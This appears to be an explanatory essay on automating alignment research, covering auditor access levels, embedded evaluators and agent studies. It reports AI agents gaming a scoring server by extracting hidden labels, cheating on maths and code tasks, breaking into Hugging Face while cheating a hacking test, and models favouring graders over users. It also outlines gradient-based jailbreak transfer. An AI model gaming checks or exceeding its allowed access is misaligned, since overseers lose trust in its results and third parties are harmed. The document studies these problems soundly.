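*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, which helps describe what the experiment left out. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

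A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. Few people could define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but anyone can recognise one, so people can train an AI to recognise them by marking its answers. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones that people also misjudge in systematic ways. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence. An AI trained on their approval would have learned to produce convincing work on the aether.

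Physics recovered because experiments eventually exposed the mistake. The paper argues that alignment can't count on this, because the mistake might only be discovered after a developer has deployed a dangerous system. It also explains why alignment involves more fuzzy work than capabilities research. Developers can usually measure better performance directly, but alignment scores are only proxies, because nobody can safely test whether a powerful model would betray its users by giving it the chance.

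On this account, the August study and the paper are consistent. The study's problem was chosen because benchmarks could settle whether a method worked, and the study cites the paper's warning about work where this isn't possible. It automated the part of a larger job that benchmarks can score, and people still have to judge what a good score implies about a real product.

The fuzzy task most relevant to tools appears in a footnote of the paper: steering a body of research, which means deciding which directions deserve resources and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. A benchmark can rank two methods for reducing sycophancy, but no benchmark ranks the importance of sycophancy against that of a failure that hasn't been discovered yet. An allocation that neglects something important may therefore look fine for years.

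Cheap agents could shift this balance without anyone deciding to shift it. Suppose that a laboratory produces ten findings a month on problems with good benchmarks and ten on problems without. If agents multiply the first number by ten and leave the second alone, 100 of the 110 findings will concern problems with benchmarks. The laboratory's priorities will not have changed, but anyone who judges its progress by its output may think they have. Managers could respond by moving people to the neglected problems. The August study proposes a division of labour that would have the opposite effect, since building benchmarks and refining the agents' methods would occupy people with scorable work too.

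Agents may eventually write the benchmarks too. The paper already counts generating test environments, as in Petri, among the things AI does in the early stages of automated research, and notes that this involves many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a transcript. If agents go on to invent the measures that other agents optimise for, the paper predicts that people will find the flaws in those measures harder to spot than flaws in measures people design. A hidden flaw in an agent-made benchmark would mislead the people who use it, as one in a human-made benchmark does, and would also carry over into every method that agents had selected by optimising for it.

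## Access to models, and the size of model an agent can afford to train

An agent can score a model on a benchmark using only the model's answers, but it needs more access to find out why the model gives those answers or to train it to give better ones. The model's developer decides how much access to allow. Compute is another limit, because full access to a model is of little use to an agent if each training run takes days on hundreds of chips.

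### What each level of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classified access by how much of a system an auditor can see. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its parameters, activations and gradients. (A gradient lists how much a result, such as the chance of a harmful answer, would change if each number in the input or the model changed slightly.) Grey-box access covers part of this. The team added the term "de facto white-box" access for cases where auditors can run any analysis on the developer's servers but can't copy the parameters. It also added "outside-the-box" access, which means information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

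Dividing access slightly differently helps in alignment research, because some questions depend on a model's history. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a researcher who has them can see when a behaviour began.

| Access | What it adds | A question it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sending inputs and reading answers | Will the model lie to a customer under pressure? |
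| Fine-tuning through an interface | Training the model on chosen examples without seeing its parameters | Can a little training bring back a harmful skill that the developer tried to remove? |
| Activations and gradients | Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and stronger attacks | Does the model represent a statement as false while asserting it? |
| Full weights | Copying the model, altering any part of it and trying any training method | Does a new way of training make the model more honest? |
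| Training checkpoints and records | Comparing the model at different stages, alongside the data it had seen | When did the behaviour first appear, and what caused it? |

Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually gets everything in this table except the checkpoints and records. A few projects, such as Olmo and Pythia, publish those as well.

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of the leading closed models had mostly used text-only access. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so an auditor with this access can find failures but can't show that there are none. The auditor also can't tell whether a result comes from the model or from the filters around it. If a request for a bomb recipe fails, the model may have refused, or it may have given the recipe and a filter blocked it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much either, because language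 models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

Gradients make it much easier to find inputs that break a model. An attacker can use them to work out which changes to the input would push the model furthest towards a harmful answer, instead of relying on trial and error. Casper and colleagues note that researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by developing them on an open-weight model and then reusing them. Full access to one model can therefore partly make up for poor access to another, at least for finding attacks.

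Their best example of what activations add concerns sycophancy. Suppose an auditor worries that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers to please them. With text alone, the auditor can compare answers to many examples and argue that they look alike. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a classifier to tell from the model's internal state which kind of user it is talking to. If no classifier can, that is much stronger evidence against sycophancy, because it suggests the model has nothing to base the flattery on. But a classifier may fail because it is weak, and a successful one proves only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

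*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that text-only access should be the minimum for any audit, since it tests the actual system instead of relying on documents about it. The same text-only audit works on any model, carries less risk for the developer, and measures how the system behaves in practice. That last advantage depends on the model treating a test like real use, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when an audit needs more than the minimum. More access doesn't guarantee better results. In the AuditBench experiment, the agent found hidden behaviours most often with tools that worked only through text.

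Developers' main objection to deeper access is that a model's parameters or trade secrets might leak. Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this risk. Auditors could work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities, or use an interface that runs their analysis for them. In another design, the developer gives auditors complete access to a mock model and mock data, which they use to write and debug their tests. The developer then runs the finished tests on the real model. This would suit AI agents, which make many small mistakes and could make them on the mock model.

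### What outside researchers can get

An outside researcher can do nearly anything with an open-weight model, as long as they can pay for the computing. Those without the hardware can read and change the activations of large models remotely through NDIF, or train models through a paid service. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, for example, lets researchers write their own training loop for an open-weight model on an ordinary computer, while the company runs the training computation on its own chips. Fine-tuning a closed model usually means sending examples to its developer, which chooses the training method and is the only one able to run the resulting model. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 worked this way.

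Access to unreleased models and training records is much rarer, but it widened in the autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the incident happened much earlier in development. Outside testers had usually seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In September, Anthropic committed to bringing independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

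According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic began in October to give six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators answer a narrow question and need approval to publish.

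METR used this access to assess how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. This may well be true, but it is a hard problem for outside research, because readers can learn what METR concluded but can't check most of the reasoning or build on it.

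OpenAI's programme followed in November, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, sent six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out what they will examine, including whether training gives models a reason to undermine their own safeguards.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. METR's access includes checkpoints and transcripts from the run.
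- Transluce, a research non-profit, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the insides of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Critics told NPR that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the complaints of Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that the assessors have narrow scopes, only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,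 was glad the programme existed and thought the assessors well chosen, but agreed that the programme did not meet the promise.

Even this limited access lets outsiders ask new questions. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour the preferences of whatever grades them over the user's instructions. Nobody could have seen that trend in a single finished model. But all these arrangements cover only a few organisations, which the companies choose. Most other outside researchers, and their agents, still have to use open-weight models and whatever the companies' public interfaces allow.

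### Nine agents and a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) is the clearest account of what agents do with small open-weight models. It addresses a problem that many alignment researchers consider central. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, using human judgements that are sometimes wrong. Researchers imitate this with two models. A small, weak model stands in for the human teacher and labels the training examples, with some mistakes, and a larger model is the student. The aim is for the student to outperform its teacher.

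In the main task, the models had to say which of two chat replies was better. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Let W be the weak teacher's accuracy, C the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels, and A its accuracy when it trains with the new method and only the teacher's labels. Then

PGR = (A − W) / (C − W)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student would reach 80 per cent with correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75 per cent has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score.

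The team used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (0.5 billion parameters) as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base (4 billion) as the student. The teacher had to do better than guessing, and the gap between the two models had to be large so that methods had room to close it. Both models were small enough that a fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each in its own sandbox, with helper code, the human researchers' baselines, and a forum for sharing results. The team gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, which helped a good deal. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a separate server, which returned a PGR.

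After five days and 800 combined agent-hours, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The experiment cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

The 0.97 is probably too high, because agents with unlimited submissions can fit their methods to the test. One trick was to repeat a training run with many random seeds, which change the result slightly, then keep the luckiest model and use it to train the next. Another was to extract the correct labels from the server. An agent submitted each of the examples it was least sure about with one answer and then the other, changing nothing else, and saw which scored higher. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was extreme, at about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the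 set-up.

The agents also cheated on two other tasks, judging solutions to maths and programming problems, which is partly why Wen and colleagues had them work on chat replies instead. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. These were good ways to get the labels, but they don't help with supervising a model on questions that nobody can check.

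### Methods that did not travel

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the best methods on maths and code, changing only their settings. The top method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the best human-tuned result. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's predictions before any training, which were much less accurate for code than for maths.

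They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic had sold to customers, using the company's own training system. This method begins by asking the untrained student which reply is better, with several wordings and with the replies in both orders. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example, and combines the two opinions into a corrected label with Bayes' rule. Suppose that the student gives reply A a 70 per cent chance of being better, the teacher has chosen reply B, and the teacher is right on 60 per cent of similar examples. The corrected chance that A is better is

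(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

so the label now leans towards A. If the student had no opinion, its 70 per cent would be 50, the answer would be 0.40, and the label would still lean towards the teacher's choice.

Sonnet 4 had roughly this problem on the production data. Its judgments were too weak to correct many labels, and the method improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise. The team suspects it prompted the model badly, since it made the model answer with a single letter without reasoning first.

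The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method failed in production, and Anthropic's summary also calls that method the agents' most effective. But according to the technical post, the method that failed was the Bayesian one, which had scored 0.78 on chat replies, while the best method scored 0.97. The team tried only one idea on Sonnet 4, so the best method hasn't been tested in production. The result is still discouraging. Anthropic concludes that agents tend to take advantage of features of the particular models and data they work with, and an agent with a single pair of small models can't find out which features those are.

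### How model size sorts ideas

Using small models also affected which ideas looked promising. Wen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning and in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt without further training, mostly failed. They attribute this to the models' limited abilities and expect that both might work on more capable models. The same limitation could have affected the human researchers too, since one of the four methods they tuned used reinforcement learning to teach the student to write helpful critiques.

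This resembles Hooker's argument about neural networks, with model size in place of the chip, and the effect could outlast the experiment. Wen and colleagues suggest keeping the agents' complete logs, including dead ends, to train later agents and to save others from repeating failures. But an agent that reads "reinforcement learning did not help" without noticing the model's size may never try it on a model where it would help.

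In the August study of ten alignment failures, reinforcement learning was rare for a different reason. The model has to generate many answers before it can learn from them, and this seldom fits into half an hour on one GPU. The models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters.

Memory helps explain why researchers choose small models. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes, and one with 72 billion takes up 144. A single H100, a common Nvidia chip for AI, has 80 gigabytes, so the larger model doesn't fit on one chip even before training, which can need several times as much memory.

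The August study did one week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter GLM-4 and another on a 72-billion-parameter model. Each run gave its twelve agents eight H100s apiece, or about 16,000 chip-hours in total. The harness scored 340 attempts on the smaller model and 227 on the larger, so an attempt used roughly 47 chip-hours on the smaller model and 71 on the larger, including any time the chips were idle. In the trial-count model, this is a steep rise in compute per run from half an hour on one chip. In 800 hours, an agent can finish 400 two-hour runs one after another, but only 16 two-day runs.

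More attempts don't always help. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found the best method 80 hours before the end, and the 112 attempts after it produced nothing better. But they had already made over a hundred attempts when they found it, and a university group with a few chips might not be able to make that many.

### Claude Sonnet 5 trains Claude Opus 4.8

The same August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, shows what an agent can do with a laboratory's access. The team gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had been through some initial training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The team wanted to imitate a future in which developers use their current model to align a stronger successor.

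The agent had to reduce ten kinds of failure at once. The team rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse, or that made the model refuse more harmless requests or notice more often that it was being tested. In about 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 solutions, and the best reached an alignment score of 65 per cent in Petri audits. The released version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

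The winning solution used only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. The paper compares this with Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers used about 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and with Llama 2-Chat, which used over 1.4 million human comparisons. The contrast overstates the agent's efficiency, because those developers were trying to make their models good at a very wide range of things, while the agent was working on ten failures that an audit could score. The agent had also spent 60 hours improving its results on that audit, so some of the 65 per cent may come from learning what the audit rewards. The study doesn't claim that the checkpoint was nearly as well aligned overall as the released model.

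To keep each attempt cheap and fast, the team let the agent create training data but not propose new training methods. In another experiment, the August study tested how much such a restriction hurts results, using sycophancy and a small, 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. One group of agents could do anything. Others had to use supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, in which the model learns to copy example answers. Another group could also use self-distillation, which trains a model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. The copy can see a cleaner version of the question, for instance one without the user's mistaken opinion.

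| What the agents could change | Best score (share of the gap closed) |
|---|---|
| Anything | 26.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus self-distillation, any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, public datasets only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |

On this model, freedom over the data helped very little without freedom over the method. The team ran each condition once, on one failure, so the small difference between the two weakest groups probably means nothing, but the gap between them and the unrestricted group is hard to dismiss.

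The checkpoint experiment seems to suggest the opposite, since data alone brought Claude Opus 4.8 most of the way to the released model's score. A large model may learn more from a few thousand good examples than a small one can. The results may also differ because the checkpoint already had some alignment training, or because the two experiments used different tests. The agent might also have passed 72 per cent if it could have changed the method. Running the four conditions above on the Claude checkpoint would help distinguish these possibilities, but only Anthropic can do that.

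### Inside and outside the laboratories

These experiments suggest that agents inside the laboratories could end up working on different problems from agents outside them. An agent that can train only small models has reason to look for clever training methods, because those produce the gains on small models. An agent that works on a company's newest model may have reason to look for better data, because a new method means changing the software that trains the company's products. Wen and colleagues write that in production a good idea also has to use the hardware efficiently and fit the existing infrastructure. This is a software lottery inside a single company, and the data-only rule in the checkpoint experiment is a mild example.

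The difference between leading laboratories and outsiders is easy to overstate, though. According to Anthropic's summary of the April study, all projects in its Fellows programme use open-weight models, and the August study used them for everything except the Claude checkpoint. Much of the research a leading laboratory pays for therefore uses models anyone can download, for the same reasons of cost and convenience that apply elsewhere. Services like Tinker should also let outsiders train larger models than they could run themselves. If so, the main division is between cheap experiments on small models and rare, expensive tests on new ones, and most researchers inside and outside the leading laboratories will run the cheap experiments.

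Some questions will remain open only to laboratories for longer. Outsiders can't study a behaviour that emerges halfway through a huge reinforcement learning run, or only while a company's staff are using an unreleased model, unless the company gives them access. Laboratories have the access to automate work on these problems, but many of the problems would make poor benchmarks because the failures are rare or take days to appear. An agent inside a laboratory could therefore have all the access it needs and still spend its time on behaviours that Petri can score.

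People outside Anthropic also can't repeat the tests on Claude Sonnet 4 or the Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint, which are the most informative about whether agents' methods work on the models people use. But the April study's code and data are public, so anyone with a good GPU can rerun it and look for mistakes in the 0.97 result.

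## Which methods and tools agents reach for on their own

Two agents with the same access, target model and benchmarks can still do different research because they make many of the choices themselves, including which language to write in, which libraries to load and, most importantly for alignment, which training method to try. But when nobody names a tool or method, agents often choose the same few.

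### Familiar libraries and languages

Much of the evidence comes from ordinary programming. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight language models 525 Python tasks. It told them to use an external library, meaning one that doesn't come with Python, without specifying which. All eight relied mostly on the same three: NumPy for arithmetic on large grids of numbers, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. The reference solutions to 305 of the tasks didn't use NumPy, but the models used it on 192 of those.

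A program can load NumPy needlessly and still be correct, so needless imports are better evidence of habit than of error. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, and the reference solutions for the same tasks used only 34. The models' counts are therefore weaker evidence of a lack of diversity than Twist and colleagues suggest, even though thousands of libraries are popular.

The models also wrote the starting code for five kinds of project, 100 times each. For a database project, every model used the SQLAlchemy library at least 99 times. For deep learning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose PyTorch, while three other models always chose its rival TensorFlow, so a model can have a very strong preference that other models don't share.

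The team then described five projects in which speed or memory safety matters, such as a trading platform that must respond quickly, and let the models pick the language. The models used Python in 58 per cent of cases and never used Rust, which is designed for these needs. Python is a defensible choice for a first draft, but when the team asked the models to rank the best languages and libraries for each project, their rankings poorly predicted what they used in their code.

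These models are old by now, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on models from 2026. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether models steer users towards their maker's products. It cites earlier work in which models favoured particular cloud services and sometimes replaced the service in a user's existing code without being asked. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a planned study in which coding agents will be told to reuse an external library, but not which one. The researchers will count the agents' preferences as systematic if, at most of the decision points, one library gets more than half the picks and ranks first for both agents and both programming languages.

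Agents' library choices look much more varied on real projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 7,888 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) written by coding agents. The agents imported 3,988 different external packages, which the study contrasts with the narrow preferences earlier work found on self-contained tasks. A pull request usually changes a project whose developers have already chosen its libraries, so much of the variety may come from those developers. An agent that joins an existing alignment project would inherit its libraries in the same way.

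### Installing a tool or writing one

An agent working on a new project has fewer existing tool choices to follow. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on four new projects with requests such as "add user authentication". No request named a tool. They ran each of the 270 combinations of project and request three times on each of three models, for a total of 2,430 runs. The agent made a clear main choice in 2,073 of them.

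The agent wrote its own code instead of installing something in 252 cases, or 12 per cent. It did so in 12 of the 20 categories of task, but custom code was the most common choice in only three. One of these was feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off), where it made up 69 per cent. Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, says custom code was the top pick in all 12 categories, but the original study's tables contradict this.

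When the agent did name a tool, it often chose the same one. GitHub Actions, which tests and publishes code automatically, took 94 per cent of the picks in its category, and the payment processor Stripe took 91 per cent in its own. The three models agreed on the top choice in 18 of the 20 categories when the team compared JavaScript and Python projects separately. Rewording a request left the top choice unchanged about 76 per cent of the time.

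Ong and Vikati's firm, Amplifying, repeated the test on two newer Anthropic models. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (July 2026) reports that these models wrote their own code much more often than the earlier ones did. The change is clearest for caching, storing recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again.

| Model | Newest training data | Custom code, all categories | Custom code, caching |
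|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.8% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 13.7% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 21.4% | 57% |

The newer models could name the products they passed over. All 16 caches that Fable 5 wrote came with a note naming Redis, a standard caching product, as the replacement if the project outgrew them. Fable 5 was also even more consistent than the older models in some categories, choosing GitHub Actions and Stripe every time.

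Amplifying sells private benchmarks to companies that make developer tools, so it benefits if those companies worry about what agents choose. Claude Code also extracted the picks from its own answers, although a manual check of 50 answers labelled as custom code found that about 80 per cent really were custom code. More importantly for alignment, the projects were three web applications and a small command-line program, not research. Researchers often have only one library for a job, or none, whereas web developers can choose among dozens of mature products for most jobs.

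### How far alignment agents converge

The two Anthropic studies of automated alignment researchers show convergence on training methods. In the April experiment with a weak teacher and a strong student, Wen and colleagues compared their nine agents, each with its own starting direction, with a second team of nine that had none. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families. They included data filtering, ensembles (which combine several models) and self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. The researchers then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' distribution across the families:

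H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents working in a family, and the sum includes every family with at least one agent. The result, in bits, measures how spread out the agents are across families.

| How nine agents are spread | H (bits) |
|---|---|
| All nine in one family | 0 |
| Eight in one family, one in another | 0.50 |
| Six in one family, three in families of their own | 1.45 |
| Nine different families | 3.17 |

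For the third row, the six agents contribute 6/9 × log₂(9/6), or 0.39, and each of the other three contributes 1/9 × log₂ 9, or 0.35.

Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few families of methods, such as self-training. The entropy of their choices fell sharply, while agents with assigned directions stayed spread out. The entropy depends on how finely the methods are grouped, since two agents working on quite different kinds of self-training count as working in the same family.

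*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the August study, found that agents tended to propose similar methods for the same type of failure. Of the methods they proposed for sycophancy, 98 per cent used self-distillation. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

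The most common type of method differed from one failure to another. Across all ten failures, 56 per cent of the methods relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, 28 per cent on preference optimisation and 14 per cent on self-distillation, but these totals don't show how little the methods varied on any one failure. Fable 5's most common tool likewise differed between projects in 13 of Amplifying's 20 categories.

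Sorting the approaches more finely, into seven to ten families for each failure, shows more variety. On average, the entropy across families stayed near half its maximum and fell slightly during a run. Most teams eventually settled on one approach, but the agents working on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end.

Agents that started from different ideas soon converged on similar methods. For jailbreaks, the August team ran three kinds of five-agent group, seven times each. In the first kind, each agent began with a different idea from a human researcher. In the second, all five shared one human idea, and in the third, they had none. The team sorted the methods into eight families and calculated the entropy of the eleven most recent. Groups with five ideas began at 1.9 bits and groups with one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20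 methods. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of group were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of ten methods in one family and one in another.

### Habit, sandbox or merit

Agents ought to settle on the best method if there is one, so convergence isn't a fault in itself. It becomes a lottery when they would have settled on the same method even if it weren't the best, because it was common in their training data or because the sandbox made it easy to use.

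The best evidence that agents favour certain methods by habit comes from Wen and colleagues, who had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance while they were developing their agents. Claude had no scores to follow and no other agents' code to copy, but its ideas were still heavily skewed towards a few directions, particularly self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed in practice, so the skew was not a reliable guide to what would work.

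Wen and colleagues' main comparison also suggests that merit doesn't fully explain which methods agents choose. The undirected agents improved more slowly and finished with lower scores than agents the team had sent in different directions. If the undirected agents had converged on the best methods, they should have done at least as well. The team ran each condition once, so luck could account for some of the gap.

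The evidence of habit is more ambiguous for software tools. Newer models picked newer products, as one would expect if training data shaped their choices. Sonnet 4.5 chose the library Prisma 79 per cent of the time for connecting a JavaScript project to a database, while Opus 4.6 always chose its newer rival Drizzle. But Drizzle may be better for these projects, and Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in training data. Ong treats the stability of the picks under rewording as evidence that training data shapes them, but the picks would also be stable if models were choosing the best tool.

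Ong also proposes a feedback loop like Arthur's, in which agents recommend a popular tool, developers build more projects with it, and those projects become training data for the next model. He hasn't measured this loop, but people have begun to adapt to the models' tendencies. He quotes Boris Cherny, Claude Code's founding engineer, who said his team built the program with languages and libraries that the model could already use well.

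The sandbox clearly matters in some cases. Fable 5 wrote its own login system for one web application because Supabase, a hosted service, needed an account and keys that only the user could create. In the trial-count model, a step that takes a person two minutes can require infinite set-up effort from an agent. According to Ong, OpenAI's Codex agent works in a cloud sandbox with no network access while it runs, which favours the languages and tools already installed there. He hasn't isolated this effect either.

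In the August study, about 74 per cent of the agents' methods trained partly on the target model's own outputs. The sandbox rules explain part of this apparent preference, because they banned text from larger models.

The agents also had a less obvious tool, a survey that the librarian agents wrote before each run. An entry for a published method gave the training objective and an ordered recipe, including the settings needed to reproduce it, so a known method took much less work to try than a new one. In a test on sycophancy with internet access switched off, agents that had the survey closed 29.4 per cent of the gap and agents without it closed 20.7 per cent. The team ran each condition once and says that repeated runs vary by more than this difference. The test also measured how well the agents scored, so it doesn't show whether a survey narrows the range of methods they try.

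There is also good evidence that agents choose methods on merit. When the August agents worked on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they began mostly with supervised fine-tuning and moved to preference optimisation around the middle of the run, after it started to score better. Agents that were only repeating a habit would not have switched. The restricted runs on sycophancy also support this. Allowing self-distillation as well as supervised fine-tuning raised the best score, and 84 per cent of the methods that passed the ability check used self-distillation. Those runs still banned preference optimisation, the main rival to self-distillation, so they don't show that self-distillation is the better of the two.

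Agents can switch only between methods that somebody has tried, so the scores can't show whether an unusual method that no agent proposed would have done better. The August team came closest to testing this by adding a novelty judge, Claude Sonnet 5, to the harness in two extra runs, one on sycophancy and one on power seeking. The judge searched the literature, rated from 1 to 100 how surprising each proposal would be to a researcher, and approved only those that scored above 60. The agents could resubmit as often as they liked, and the benchmarks and compute stayed the same.

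| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Novelty of the winning method, normal run | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winning method, with the judge | 64 | 66 |
| Benchmark score with the judge, against the normal run | Better | About the same |
| Petri audit with the judge, against the normal run | Worse | Much safer |

The rise in novelty comes partly from the setup, since the harness discarded everything the judge found obvious, and Claude models also gave the final novelty ratings. The other rows are more informative. If the agents' usual methods had been the best available, banning obvious proposals should have lowered their benchmark scores, but it didn't for either failure. On power seeking, the less obvious method was also far safer in the audits, so the agents had been missing a better method than those they usually found.

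On sycophancy, the usual method did better in the audits, and the novel one barely improved on the untrained model. But this doesn't explain why the agents chose the usual method, because they never saw the audit results, and the novel method was ahead on the scores they could see. They may have chosen the better method by luck, or the published work they drew on may reflect experience of what works outside benchmarks.

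The experiment used one extra run per failure, so it can show that better alternatives sometimes exist, but not how often. A method could also satisfy the judge and still use preference optimisation, because the judge ignored standard machinery and rated the training signal and how the agent built its data. So the result for power seeking doesn't mean that the 95 per cent chose the wrong family of methods, since they may have used the right one too predictably.

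Human researchers also tend towards obvious ideas. Without the judge, the agents' winning methods were about as novel as the ideas that experienced researchers submitted for the same failures. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared a core mechanism, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without it. But the human ideas came from 28 people with different educations, while every agent that proposed a method in the main runs was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8.

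## Whether cheap code cancels the lottery, and what chips still decide

Agents sometimes write their own code when they could have installed a product, and newer models do so more often. An agent that can build any tool it needs has less reason to choose ideas based on which tools exist, so easily written code could end the software lottery. It would affect the hardware lottery less, because every program still has to run on chips designed for particular uses.

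### The case that agents end the software lottery

When an idea lacks software, it is usually because no programmer has had time to write it, as with the models that TransformerLens was slow to support. If an agent can write the code for an unusual model in an afternoon, the lack of existing code hardly matters. The choice of programming language also matters less, because an agent can write in whichever one suits the idea and translate the program later.

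Agents have already done large translations of this kind. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript toolkit Bun, ported it to the programming language Rust with the help of AI agents. Porting suits agents unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do, and they can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. A new kind of interpretability tool has no old version to compare against. Researchers could test it on artificial data with known answers, as Korznikov and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders. But somebody has to design that test, and a tool that passes can still give misleading results on a real model.

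AI systems have also improved kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a chip. AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly, keeping the versions that score best. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the system had made one of Gemini's training kernels, for matrix multiplication, 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1 per cent. The task was well suited to automation because speed is easy to measure and wrong answers are easy to spot.

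The task also helped the dominant method. Google trains Gemini at such a scale that a 1 per cent saving is worth a lot of money, but no company has the same incentive to speed up an unpopular research idea. An agent could write a kernel for that idea just as easily, but if companies use most of their agents on the operations they already run, automation will speed up the leading methods more than the alternatives.

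### What free code does to the odds

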